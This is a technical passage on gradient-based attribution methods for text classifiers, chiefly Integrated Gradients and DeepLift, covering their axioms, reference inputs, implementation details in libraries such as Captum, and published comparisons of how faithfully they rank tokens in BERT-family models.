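In the toy model, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs through the points $(t,t)$, where $t$ goes from 0 to 1. Up to $t=0.5$ the output rises and both gradients are 1. After that the output stays at 1 and both gradients are 0. The average gradient is 0.5, and each input has moved by 1, so IG gives 0.5 and 0.5. The scores add up to the change in output. (DeepLift also avoids the flat region, by comparing activations with those on a reference input.)

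For a real network, a program replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ equally spaced points:

$$\text{IG}_i(x)\approx(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

With 5 steps, IG gives the toy model's two inputs 0.4 each, because two of the five points lie on the slope. With 25 steps, it gives them 0.48 each. With one step, the only point is the input itself, so IG from an all-zero reference equals InputXGrad, as *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) points out.

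Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the attributions within 5% of the true change in output, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise developers to check the sum and add steps if it is off. They also used the method to debug a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they ask for, and found that it treated the name "Charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

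### What the axioms leave open

The main argument for IG is mathematical. Sundararajan and colleagues set out properties, or axioms, that they think any attribution method should have. Three of them are central:

- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the reference differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a score other than zero. InputXGrad violates this for $f=\min(1,x)$ at $x=2$ with a reference of 0, since the gradient there is 0.
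- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however they are built inside. Gradients have this property, and DeepLift lacks it.
- **Completeness:** the scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$. This implies sensitivity.

Two further axioms require that a feature with no effect gets a score of zero, and that the attributions for a weighted sum of models equal the same weighted sum of the models' attributions. A theorem from economics about splitting a project's cost among its users shows that only methods that integrate gradients along a path satisfy all these requirements. If interchangeable inputs with equal values must also get equal scores, the straight line is the only single path that qualifies.

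That result is weaker than it sounds because, as Sundararajan and colleagues concede, a method that averages over many paths can satisfy the same axioms and give different scores. Their example is $f=\min(x_1,x_2)$ at (1, 3) with a reference of (0, 0). IG gives the entire change of 1 to $x_1$, which is the smaller input all along the path. The Shapley-Shubik method, which switches the inputs on one at a time in every possible order, gives each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two methods "somewhat subjective".

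An erasure test would match Shapley-Shubik rather than IG here. Setting either input to zero changes the output from 1 to 0, so both matter equally. A rationale containing only IG's top-ranked input would have an output of 0, the worst possible sufficiency.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attribution scores but does little to constrain how that sum is divided among tokens. For a total of 1, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 satisfy it as well as 0.5 and 0.5. The axioms therefore don't guarantee that removing the top-scoring 10% of tokens would change the prediction most. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that IG's straight path doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

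Sundararajan and colleagues designed IG to satisfy axioms because they thought erasure tests could not distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or an unnatural input. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that no attribution method can meet even a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and they see choosing a method as choosing which axioms to keep.

### Adding up the dimensions or taking a norm

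The axioms apply to each of the 768 numbers in a token's embedding, so someone has to turn 768 scores into one. Adding them up keeps the sign and preserves completeness. The alternative is the norm, the length of the vector of scores, which is never negative. Here is an invented example with two dimensions:

| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Sum | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.78 |
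| Token B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| Token C | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.32 |

For the same model and gradients, the sum ranks the tokens B, A, C. The norm ranks them A, C, B, which puts B last even though it supports the prediction most.

Like raw attention, a norm does not separate words that support the prediction from words that oppose it. A sum can hide a token whose dimensions have large effects that cancel out. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review in which the word "eastwood" gets the highest score from the norm of the gradient, the lowest from InputXGrad, and a middling one from IG. A developer checking whether the classifier had learned to react to famous names would get no clear answer.

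In tests with planted words, Bastings and colleagues found that the gradient norm worked much better on BERT than the sums did. Layer normalisation may partly explain this, since it pushes each token's sum towards zero but leaves the individual entries large.

Papers differ in whether they sum a token's attributions across dimensions or take their norm. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) uses the sum. *DBR* (2025), which uses IG to find words that a classifier relies on as shortcuts, takes the norm. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) defines a token's IG score as a sum but uses a norm to decide which tokens to mask during training. This choice can reverse the ranking, so results reported for "Integrated Gradients" are incomplete without it.

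### The reference input

IG divides the difference between the model's outputs at the actual input and at a reference input among the input features, so its scores depend on the reference. In the toy model, moving the reference from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0) changes the scores from 0.5 and 0.5 to about 0.17 and 0.33. With (0.5, 0.5) as the reference, both scores are 0 because the output there is already 1.

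Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that contains no signal and for which the model's output is near zero. They use a black picture for images and all-zero embeddings for text, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. They acknowledge that an all-zero embedding is not a valid input. With this reference and the probability as output, completeness makes the scores add up to the null difference, which was 0.45 in the worked film review.

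Integrated Gradients (IG) with a zero baseline may have no advantage over InputXGrad on BERT. Bastings and colleagues compared the two methods on nine datasets, and their precision on BERT was the same to two decimal places on every one, though the scores often differed on LSTMs. Li and colleagues also found that the two methods' sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores on BERT differed by at most 0.01 on SST and IMDB.

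Layer normalisation probably explains the match between IG and InputXGrad. If halving all the embeddings leaves the output unchanged, it doubles the gradients. Each step on the path then gives a multiple of the InputXGrad scores, so the average over steps has the same ranking. Nearly all of the change in output happens so close to zero that the steps miss it. *LibraGrad* (2024) proves a version of this for layer normalisation alone: with a fixed number of steps and a zero reference, the IG scores approach zero as $\varepsilon$ does. The match should be looser if the code shrinks only the word embeddings and not the position embeddings.

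Many studies use the embedding of the padding token, which extends short texts to a common length, as the baseline. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) argues for the mask token instead. BERT's pretraining used this token to replace hidden words, so its embedding should favour no particular word. The padding token's embedding was not trained this way and could happen to lie close to that of a real word.

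Enguehard's results support the change. With a BERT classifier, replacing padding with the mask token raised the comprehensiveness of IG from 0.235 to 0.345 on SST and from 0.117 to 0.302 on IMDB. These are original, unnormalised scores for the top 20% of tokens. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, found that masks also bring the model's output closer to zero than padding does. For sequences of 25 tokens, the output was 0.05 with masks and 0.80 with padding. For a single token, the outputs were nearly the same, at 1.36 and 1.40.

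Integrated Gradients also requires a choice about how the reference input treats special tokens. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) leaves the embeddings of the classification, separator and padding tokens unchanged in the reference, so that these tokens score zero and all the attribution goes to words.

The mask token is not available for every model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses it for a model trained on masking, and argues that models trained only to predict the next token have no equivalent, because they never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that IG from a zero reference distorts attributions in large language models, because part of the path lies outside anything they were trained on. By contrast, *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attribution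 scores to choose tokens for steering a model's behaviour, found IG the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried on such models. Neither result is conclusive for a fine-tuned BERT, which was pretrained with the mask token.

### Steps, logits and probabilities

Using more steps in Integrated Gradients brings the sum of the scores closer to the true change in output but hardly improves their ranking. When Enguehard went from 50 to 250 steps on SST, the gap between the sum and the true change fell from 0.304 to 0.055, but comprehensiveness rose only from 0.345 to 0.352. Bastings and colleagues likewise saw little benefit from using 1,000 steps instead of 100, except in some tests that used probabilities.

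The choice between explaining the logit and explaining the probability matters more for IG than for InputXGrad. In a classifier with a single output logit, the gradient of the probability $p$ is the gradient of the logit times $p(1-p)$. At a given input, this factor is the same for all tokens, so InputXGrad ranks them the same way in both cases. Along the IG path, however, the factor changes with $p$. It is 0.25 where $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.05 where $p$ is 0.95. IG on probabilities therefore gives the most weight to gradients from the part of the path where $p$ is near 0.5.

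Bastings and colleagues got better results from logits than from probabilities when they used the mask token as the reference. On SST, IG put a planted word at the top in 71% of cases with logits and 48% with probabilities. When Kim and colleagues tested their variant of IG on images, logits did worse than probabilities in all nine settings. The evidence on text favours logits, but it comes from one set of planted-word tests.

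### Paths that pass through no word

Each token in BERT's vocabulary is a separate point in the embedding space, and there is usually no token halfway between "good" and the padding token. The network can still compute an output at that point, but its training didn't include such inputs, so the gradient there may be little use for understanding how the model handles language. Images are different because darkening a photograph halfway still produces a photograph.

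Sanyal and Ren tried to keep the path close to real words. Their Discretized IG starts at the input word, finds a suitable neighbour in the vocabulary, and adjusts the neighbour's entries so that each lies between the corresponding entries of the word and the reference. It then repeats the process from there. For BERT on SST, this method reduced the average distance to the nearest word from 0.302 to 0.249 and raised comprehensiveness from 0.237 to 0.292. It did better than IG and other gradient methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

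The improvement may not come from the careful choice of neighbours. When Sanyal and Ren picked words at random from the whole vocabulary, using DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) on IMDB, they still got about 90% of the improvement over IG in log-odds. Log-odds here measures how far the log of the predicted class's probability falls when the top-ranked words are blanked out.

Enguehard sees a different problem. IG moves all the words at once, so the points along the path may form sentences with another meaning or none. Sequential IG moves one word at a time from the mask token to its real embedding and leaves the others in place. The table gives comprehensiveness for BERT on SST, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes (RT), another set of film reviews, with padding or the mask token as the reference:

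| Method | SST, padding | SST, mask | IMDB, padding | IMDB, mask | RT, padding | RT, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.235 | 0.345 | 0.117 | 0.302 | 0.201 | 0.307 |
| Discretized IG | 0.292 | 0.287 | 0.192 | 0.207 | 0.267 | 0.293 |
| Sequential IG | 0.393 | 0.392 | 0.352 | 0.364 | 0.360 | 0.390 |

Discretized IG outperforms plain IG on all three datasets when the reference is padding, but does worse on all three when it is the mask token. Using a better reference improved IG more than following a path close to real words, which casts doubt on the idea that the empty space between word embeddings is the main problem.

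Sequential IG does best, but Enguehard needed about five days to explain BERT's predictions on 2,000 IMDB reviews with it. Masking each word in turn and rerunning the model gives the same ranking with much less computation and no gradients. The rankings match because Sequential IG changes only one word at a time, so by completeness, a word's score equals the model's output for the full text minus its output with that word masked. This equivalence also helps explain the method's high scores, since it comes close to running the erasure test on each word. It also means that Sequential IG again misses duplicate evidence, giving scores of 0 and 0 in the saturation example.

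Sinha Roy and Kundu combined the two ideas, using evenly spaced points near real words and taking the mask token as the reference. For BERT on SST, their method reached a comprehensiveness of 0.293, compared with 0.237 for IG. But their figure for IG almost matches the one Enguehard got with padding as the reference, and Enguehard's plain IG reached 0.345 with the mask token, so the new path probably contributed little to the improvement. The median error in completeness was also large, at 26% for their method and 44% for Discretized IG, so the attributions only loosely satisfy the axiom meant to justify them.

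The most recent comparison on text, by Kim and colleagues in 2026, finds no clear gain from a new path either. Their Spectral IG brings in the broad structure of an input before its details, which works well for images. They tested it on 500 texts per setting, using a score that is higher when adding the top-ranked tokens restores the prediction quickly and removing them destroys it quickly:

| Method | SST, BERT-base | IMDB, BERT-base | IMDB, BERT-large |
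|---|---|---|---|
| InputXGrad | 0.238 | 0.215 | 0.195 |
| IG | 0.268 | 0.228 | 0.162 |
| Spectral IG, nearly straight path | 0.269 | 0.223 | 0.164 |
| Spectral IG, usual setting for images | 0.245 | 0.155 | 0.171 |

Spectral IG matches plain IG on BERT-base only when its path is almost straight. Kim and colleagues conclude that the order that suits images has no clear meaning for word embeddings, and they present Spectral IG as a method for images. On BERT-large, InputXGrad beat every path they tried.

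## The case for DeepLift

Integrated Gradients (IG) needs many backward passes to account for the flat regions of a network, and DeepLift aims for much the same result with one. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes the method. DeepLift runs the network on the real input and on a reference input, and records every neuron's activation both times. It then explains the difference between the two outputs by passing that difference back from each neuron to the neurons that feed it, until it reaches the input.

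As with IG, the scores depend on the reference. Shrikumar and colleagues used a blank background for images of handwritten digits. For DNA, they used either the average frequency of each letter or shuffled copies of the sequence. They did not test the method on text.

### Multipliers and the Rescale rule

For any activation $x$, let $\Delta x$ be its value on the real input minus its value on the reference input. DeepLift gives each input $x_i$ of a neuron $t$ a contribution $C_{x_i\to t}$, and the contributions have to add up to the neuron's own difference:

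$$\sum_i C_{x_i\to t}=\Delta t$$

This is the completeness property of IG under another name (summation-to-delta). Dividing a contribution by the input's difference gives a multiplier:

$$m_{x\to t}=\frac{C_{x\to t}}{\Delta x}$$

A multiplier is a slope, like a gradient, but over the whole distance from the reference. Multipliers also combine across layers as gradients do. If $x$ affects $z$ through a layer of neurons $h_1, h_2, \dots$, then

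$$m_{x\to z}=\sum_k m_{x\to h_k}\,m_{h_k\to z}$$

A program can compute all of DeepLift's multipliers in a single backward pass. In a weighted sum, the multiplier of each input is its weight. For a nonlinear function of one input, $y=f(x)$, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to $\Delta y/\Delta x$. If $\Delta x$ is close to zero, DeepLift uses the ordinary gradient instead, to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

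The toy model $f=\min(1,\,x_1+x_2)$ at (1, 1), where InputXGrad gave both inputs a score of zero, illustrates the rule. With (0, 0) as the reference, the sum $x_1+x_2$ goes from 0 to 2 and the output from 0 to 1, so the multiplier from the sum to the output is 1/2. The multiplier from each input to the sum is 1. Each input changes by 1, so each gets a score of 1 × 1/2 × 1 = 0.5. These scores match the exact IG scores, which IG with 25 steps approximated as 0.48 each.

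DeepLift also avoids sudden jumps in the scores. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 until its input reaches 10, after which the output rises one for one with the input. At an input of 10.1, the output is 0.1. DeepLift gives the input a score of 0.1, but InputXGrad gives it 10.1, because the gradient jumps from 0 to 1 when the input passes 10.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) proves that DeepLift with the Rescale rule is an ordinary backward pass in which the ratio $\Delta y/\Delta x$ replaces the gradient at each nonlinear function. DeepLift then multiplies the result by the input's difference from the reference. The ratio is the function's average slope between its reference input and its actual input. IG averages the gradient of the whole network along a path, while DeepLift averages each function's slope separately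 and multiplies the averages. The two can differ because a product of averages does not generally equal the average of the products.

Ancona and colleagues set random groups of features to zero and checked how well the sum of those features' scores predicted the change in output. DeepLift and Integrated Gradients agreed very closely on most networks, for both images and text. The exception was an LSTM on IMDB, where DeepLift failed to produce meaningful results. An LSTM's gates multiply activations by one another, and Ancona and colleagues advise against using this form of DeepLift on such networks.

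### RevealCancel

The Rescale rule can miss an input that matters. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at (1, 3), it attributes the whole change in output to $x_1$, as IG does. Shrikumar and colleagues' second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative contributions separately. It averages the effect of each part with and without the other, which gives both inputs 0.5 in this example.

Much of the original evidence for DeepLift supports its RevealCancel rule specifically. On the digits, DeepLift with RevealCancel was better than the gradient-based methods at finding the pixels to erase to turn one digit into another, and using Rescale on some layers made it worse. On simulated DNA, the least noisy version used Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected one. Captum, a widely used PyTorch library of attribution methods, implements only Rescale, according to its *DeepLift*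 documentation page. Experiments that use Captum therefore don't test the versions that did best in 2017.

### Where products break completeness

DeepLift's Rescale rule applies to functions of one input, so it doesn't cover the product of two inputs. For $f=x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) with (0, 0) as the reference, the output rises from 0 to 1. The gradient with respect to each input is the value of the other input. Along the IG path that value grows from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5, so IG assigns 0.5 to each input. An implementation of DeepLift that keeps the ordinary gradient for products uses the final value, 1, and assigns 1 to each input, so its scores add up to 2, twice the actual change in the output.

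The result also depends on how the function is written. The same product equals $\tfrac12\left[(x_1+x_2)^2-x_1^2-x_2^2\right]$, which contains only sums and functions of one input. Rescale gives 0.5 and 0.5 for this version. DeepLift therefore lacks implementation invariance, one of the axioms behind IG.

A transformer contains such products in every layer, first queries times keys and then attention weights times value vectors. Consider a text of ten tokens. On an all-zero reference without position information, all ten look the same to the network, so each gets a weight of 0.1. The table follows two tokens through the second multiplication, with invented numbers and a single entry of the value vector:

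| | Weight | Value | Product | Credit with ordinary gradients | Credit with averaged factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.1 → 0.6 | 0 → 2 | 0 → 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Token B | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0 → 14 | 0 → 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Ordinary gradients credit token A with 1.2 for the change in its value and another 1.0 for the change in its weight. Token B contributes more but comes second, so the error can alter the ranking as well as the total. (The credit for the weight then passes back to the query and the keys, so it doesn't all end up with token A.) The last column uses the average of each factor's reference value and real value, which is always exact for a product:

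$$ab-a'b'=(a-a')\,\frac{b+b'}{2}+(b-b')\,\frac{a+a'}{2}$$

Softmax causes a different problem, since each weight depends on all the scores. If two scores go from (0, 0) to (0, 2), the weights go from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.12, 0.88). The first weight falls by 0.38 although its score is unchanged, so dividing the change in the weight by the change in its score means dividing by zero. If the first score had risen by 0.001, the ratio would be about −380.

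Ali and colleagues proved that InputXGrad's attributions collapse to almost zero at layer normalisation, and the same happens to DeepLift wherever the reference enters the normalisation as zeros. For example, the layer turns both (2, −2) and (3, −3) into (1, −1), so the gradient along that direction is almost zero. An implementation of DeepLift that uses the ordinary gradient therefore assigns almost nothing to a change from (0, 0) to (2, −2), even though the output changes from (0, 0) to (1, −1).

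### What the implementations do

Shrikumar and colleagues left open how DeepLift should handle recurrent networks and maximum operations, and gave no rule for products of two activations. Ancona and colleagues kept the ordinary gradient for nonlinear operations with several inputs, as the public DeepLift code did in 2017.

Later libraries often did the same without making it obvious. A program has to recognise an operation before it can replace the gradient, usually by looking it up in a list. *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a page for users of the DNA-analysis library tangermeme, warns that the attributions will be incorrect if any nonlinear layer, even a standard one, is missing from the list. PyHealth, a library for medical data, applies the Rescale rule to elementwise activation functions and uses ordinary gradients for everything else.

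For years, Captum's implementation of DeepLift handled only modules, the components a programmer registers as parts of the network. It did not cover a softmax or matrix product computed with a plain function call. If none of a network's nonlinear operations are registered, Captum leaves every gradient unchanged, and DeepLift reduces to the gradient times the difference from the reference, which is InputXGrad when the reference is all zeros.

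A 2020 bug report, reproduced in Lightrun's *Large DeepLift delta with BERT explicit softmax init*, suggests that Hugging Face's BERT, a standard implementation, was close to this case. The implementation called softmax as a function, and its hidden activation functions were not registered as modules either. The DeepLift scores missed the true change in output by 1.93. When the user who filed the report registered softmax as a module so that Captum's softmax rule would apply, the error grew to about 12 million. Division by very small differences is a likely cause, since it produces huge multipliers that the ordinary gradients in the earlier products don't cancel.

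Changing a normalisation step in the softmax rule later reduced the completeness error from about 1.3 million to 8.5 on a 12-layer BERT fine-tuned on IMDB. That error is still too large, since a probability can change by at most 1. Yet the user found the new ranking similar to IG's, so a ranking can be reasonable even when completeness fails badly.

As of June 2026, Captum's code also handles many function calls. For products and matrix multiplication, it averages the factors as in the formula above, which gives 0.5 and 0.5 for $x_1x_2$. A comment in the code credits this split to SHAP, another attribution library, so two programs that offer "DeepLift" could treat products differently.

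Softmax now subtracts the largest score, takes exponentials, adds them up and divides, with a separate rule for each step. By the code's arithmetic, this still fails when the scores go from (0, 0) to (0, 2). Subtracting the largest score leaves the second one at 0 in both runs, so its multiplier is 0, and the first score has no difference to multiply. Both scores therefore get zero attribution, even though the second weight rises by 0.38.

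Captum's list includes neither layer normalisation nor the fused function that PyTorch can use to compute a whole attention step at once, so both should keep their ordinary gradients. Completeness now holds at the products that Captum recognises, but not across a whole transformer.

Developers of related methods have written rules specifically for transformers. LXT's *Drop-in replacements* lists those of a library for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output itself back through the network. (Ancona and colleagues show that a common version matches DeepLift with an all-zero reference if the network has no bias terms and its activation functions are zero at zero.) The three approaches compare as follows:

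| Operation | Captum with modules only | Captum, June 2026 | LXT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two activations | Ordinary gradient | Averaged factors | Even split between the factors |
| Softmax called as a function | Ordinary gradient | Separate rules for each step | Rule from a Taylor approximation |
| Normalisation | Ordinary gradient | Ordinary gradient | Credit passes through unchanged (for a variant that doesn't subtract the mean) |

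Ali and colleagues' correction for InputXGrad holds the scaling factor constant at the normalisation step, as does the 2025 study of decomposition methods that adopted part of the correction. These rules could be added to DeepLift, but that would make it a different method from the one in the BERT comparisons.

### What "DeepLift" means in the BERT comparisons

In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) ran Captum's DeepLift on DistilBERT with the padding token as the reference. They compared its token rankings with those of other methods on 500 texts from each of five datasets. Kendall's τ between DeepLift and IG ranged from 0.05 on SST to 0.22 on a dataset of sentence pairs. A τ of 0.05 means the two methods order 52.5% of token pairs the same way, where chance would give 50%.

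Some disagreement is normal in these data, where agreement between even IG and a close variant of it was only 0.39 to 0.55. But DeepLift and IG disagree much more than that, although they agreed closely on most of Ancona and colleagues' networks. Ordinary gradients in the attention layers would explain the gap, though the padding reference may also have affected IG. Neely and colleagues instead conclude that agreement between methods is a poor test of an explanation.

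The main comparison of the five methods is Chrysostomou and Aletras's 2022 study on BERT. They define DeepLift in one sentence that gives an all-zero embedding as the reference but omits how the method treats products, softmax or normalisation. They used Hugging Face's BERT-base. If they also used Captum or similar code from that time, their "DeepLift" was probably InputXGrad with the Rescale rule at a few activation functions. It was not identical to InputXGrad, since the two methods' scores differ by up to 0.10 on some datasets. Sarpong and Commey want studies to report such choices, and list the reference and the rule for passing credit back as the two that define DeepLift.

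A poor score in these comparisons, even one below random, is therefore good evidence against using the DeepLift code of that period on BERT. It is much weaker evidence against explaining a prediction by differences from a reference, because the code probably used few such differences inside the network. But a flaw in the method is partly responsible too. Shrikumar and colleagues defined no rule for the products in attention, so the libraries had no correct version to implement.

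Better rules might not raise DeepLift's scores much. A DeepLift that handled every operation well would approximate IG, and IG with an all-zero reference ranked tokens on BERT about as well as InputXGrad did. Repeating the comparisons with averaged factors, a rule for normalisation and the mask token as the reference would show how much of DeepLift's poor performance came from the code.

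## The view that no method is best everywhere

An attribution method can have a good argument behind its formula and still rank tokens unfaithfully on a particular classifier. Many researchers therefore expect the best method to vary with the task, the network and perhaps even the individual text.

### Winners by task and network

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) ran an early broad comparison of explanation methods. They trained a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, classifying the sentiment of tweets, and classifying the sentiment of long film reviews. Of the five main methods, they tested only InputXGrad. They also tested others, including the plain gradient and LIME, which removes random sets of words from a text and fits a simple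 linear model to the resulting outputs.

The study scored each method on five criteria. The first was faithfulness, measured by masking tokens in ranked order, 10% at a time, and recording how quickly the classifier's performance fell. The second was agreement with words that people had marked, and the third was how well the scores predicted the model's confidence. The last two were whether similar activity inside the network led to similar explanations, first between copies of a model and then between texts.

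InputXGrad had the best average score over the five criteria in four of the nine combinations of task and network. The plain gradient and LIME were each best in two, and another gradient method was best in one. For BERT, the best method was different on each of the three tasks: LIME on sentence pairs, the plain gradient on film reviews and InputXGrad on tweets.

Some of these wins are narrow. LIME beat InputXGrad on sentence pairs by 0.809 to 0.796, and the average includes agreement with people, which measures plausibility. The faithfulness scores for BERT show a much larger effect of how InputXGrad turns 768 numbers into one. Lower scores are better:

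| Ranking | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| InputXGrad, norm | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| InputXGrad, mean | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| Plain gradient, norm | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Random | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |

The mean ranks tokens in the same order as the sum, since it only divides each sum by 768. With either one, InputXGrad performs about as well as random on two tasks and clearly worse on the third. With the norm, it is among the best methods on two tasks but only ties with random on film reviews, as the plain gradient does. InputXGrad can therefore rank near the top or the bottom of the same table, depending on whether the mean or the norm is used.

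Zhao and Aletras (2024), in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, tested all five main methods on 15 tasks in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi. They compared models for a single language with two models pretrained on about 100 languages, mBERT and XLM-R. They divided each score by that of a random ranking, so values above 1 are better than random. These are some of their comprehensiveness scores:

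| Task and model | Attention | Scaled attention | InputXGrad | IG | DeepLift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, BERT | 1.56 | 1.56 | 1.16 | 1.68 | 1.20 |
| SST, RoBERTa | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.27 | 1.44 | 1.34 |
| SST, mBERT | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.04 | 1.48 | 1.31 |
| SST, XLM-R | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.08 | 0.99 |
| News topics, BERT | 2.54 | 2.60 | 1.54 | 2.40 | 1.64 |

On SST, IG leads with three of the four models, but scaled attention leads with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT pretrained on more text. Scaled attention also leads on news topics with BERT. IG is well ahead of InputXGrad on BERT here, although earlier tests found the two almost equal. The winner depends on the test too. For sufficiency on SST, IG leads with RoBERTa, and scaled attention is just ahead with BERT, at 1.18 to 1.16. (Tests that retrain a classifier on the selected words also have different winners on different tasks.)

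Zhao and Aletras also used "soft" versions of both tests, which alter every token in proportion to its score instead of keeping or deleting it. All five methods had a soft comprehensiveness of 1.20 for BERT on SST. Either the methods are equally good by this standard or the soft test is not sensitive enough to separate them.

One method can, however, win consistently across models and datasets. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) compared four methods on 16 combinations of model and dataset, counting how many top-ranked tokens had to be dropped before the predicted label changed. KernelSHAP, which estimates a token's effect by dropping many different subsets of the text, needed the fewest in all 16. IG was best or tied for best among the three gradient methods in 15. But KernelSHAP and the test both dropped tokens by replacing them with the "unknown"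 token, which IG also used as its reference input. The consistent order may therefore partly reflect how well each method matched the test.

### Tokenisers and model size

On average, all five methods scored higher on comprehensiveness, relative to random, with mBERT than with single-language BERT models, by 0.10. They scored lower with XLM-R than with single-language RoBERTa models, by 0.23. Zhao and Aletras suggest two causes, the model's size and its tokeniser, which splits text into tokens.

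Tokenisers that cover many languages tend to split more words. Spanish BERT keeps "desagradable" ("unpleasant") whole, while mBERT splits it into three pieces. In the English datasets, XLM-R's tokeniser splits about 26% of words and RoBERTa's about 8%. When a word is split, a method has to divide its importance among several tokens, and a short rationale may include only part of the word.

Across languages, a larger gap in the number of pieces per word went with a larger loss of comprehensiveness, with a correlation of −0.91. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because it comes from only six points. Three compare BERT with mBERT, and three compare RoBERTa with the large version of XLM-R, which has at least four times as many parameters. The pairs with the larger tokeniser gap therefore also had the larger size gap.

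A better experiment replaced XLM-R's tokeniser with that of French RoBERTa and adapted the embeddings to match, but kept the pretrained weights in the rest of the network. On the French tasks, IG's comprehensiveness rose from 1.07 to 1.44, compared with 1.67 on French RoBERTa itself, and attention's rose from 1.09 to 1.39. This is fairly strong evidence that the tokeniser matters, though for only one language.

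Model size probably matters too. Going from BERT-base to BERT-large lowered the average comprehensiveness on SST from 1.43 to 1.27. But across the three English tasks, IG rose slightly, from 1.69 to 1.73, while the other four methods fell. A ranking of methods on BERT-base may therefore not hold for a larger model.

### The same classifier trained twice

Each score from Zhao and Aletras comes from one trained classifier, the best of three training runs. A gap like the one between 1.68 and 1.56 could change with another run, because retraining alone can change which tokens a method ranks highest.

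*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* measured this effect in BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each, fine-tuned on four datasets. The researchers trained each classifier twice, changing only the random starting values of the new layers on top. The two copies gave the same label on 88 to 98% of texts.

For texts with the same label, the researchers compared the top 25% of tokens by dividing the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either. Identical sets score 100, and two random sets score about 14. Both copies classified one SST sentence about "a deftly wrought suspense yarn" as positive, but their top six tokens shared only "at" and "yarn", for a score of 20. IG averaged 56, meaning that roughly 72% of the top-ranked tokens were the same. The other three methods averaged 65 to 68.

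The researchers count it as a failure when a method ranks words differently for two copies of a model, since they expect equivalent models to get equivalent explanations. But two copies can give the same label for different reasons. If a review contains several words of praise, one copy may rely on "suspense" and the other on a different word. Both rankings could then be faithful, and a method that gave both copies the same ranking would be wrong about at least one of them.

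The researchers replaced the trained top layers with random ones, so the network could no longer match texts to their labels. IG's explanations still had an average overlap of 50 with those for the trained classifier. The plain gradient's overlap was 69, slightly higher than the 68 between two trained copies. Only KernelSHAP changed much, dropping from 65 to 29. The randomized network kept the trained classifier's encoder, which explains some of the overlap, but much of what the gradient methods highlighted still seems to come from the encoder rather than the final decision.

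In their study of out-of-domain settings, Chrysostomou and Aletras compared classifiers trained on different data. For SST and IMDB, they measured the overlap between the two classifiers' top 20% of tokens. The overlap was 0.34 with DeepLift and 0.68 with InputXGrad, while for random rankings it would be 0.20.

InputXGrad looks far more stable, but a stable ranking may not be faithful. A method that always ranked the longest words first would have an overlap of 1 between any two classifiers and reveal nothing about either. The restaurant-review classifier, which highlighted "behavior" instead of "funny", may really have used different words. We can't know the correct overlap without knowing how much the two classifiers differ. InputXGrad's stability may come partly from the embeddings it multiplies by the gradient, if fine-tuning changes those embeddings only a little.

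### Built-in preferences

Some of the disagreement between methods may come from biases in the methods themselves. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for such biases by training classifiers on data that contained nothing to learn. Each sequence had 20 tokens in random order and a random label. One dataset contained only periods and commas, another used "table", "the" and periods, and a third used different punctuation marks. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on 8,000 sequences per dataset, with ten random seeds each. As intended, the classifiers did no better than chance.

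No position carried information about the label, so a method without positional preferences should rank each position first about equally often. Kamp and colleagues measured how far each method departed from this, using a distance from 0 (no preference) to 1. On BERT, the distances across the three datasets were 0.39 to 0.53 for the plain gradient and 0.18 to 0.37 for InputXGrad. For IG, they were 0.17 to 0.31 when the gradients were multiplied by the input and 0.11 to 0.23 when they were not. Kamp and colleagues did not test attention or DeepLift.

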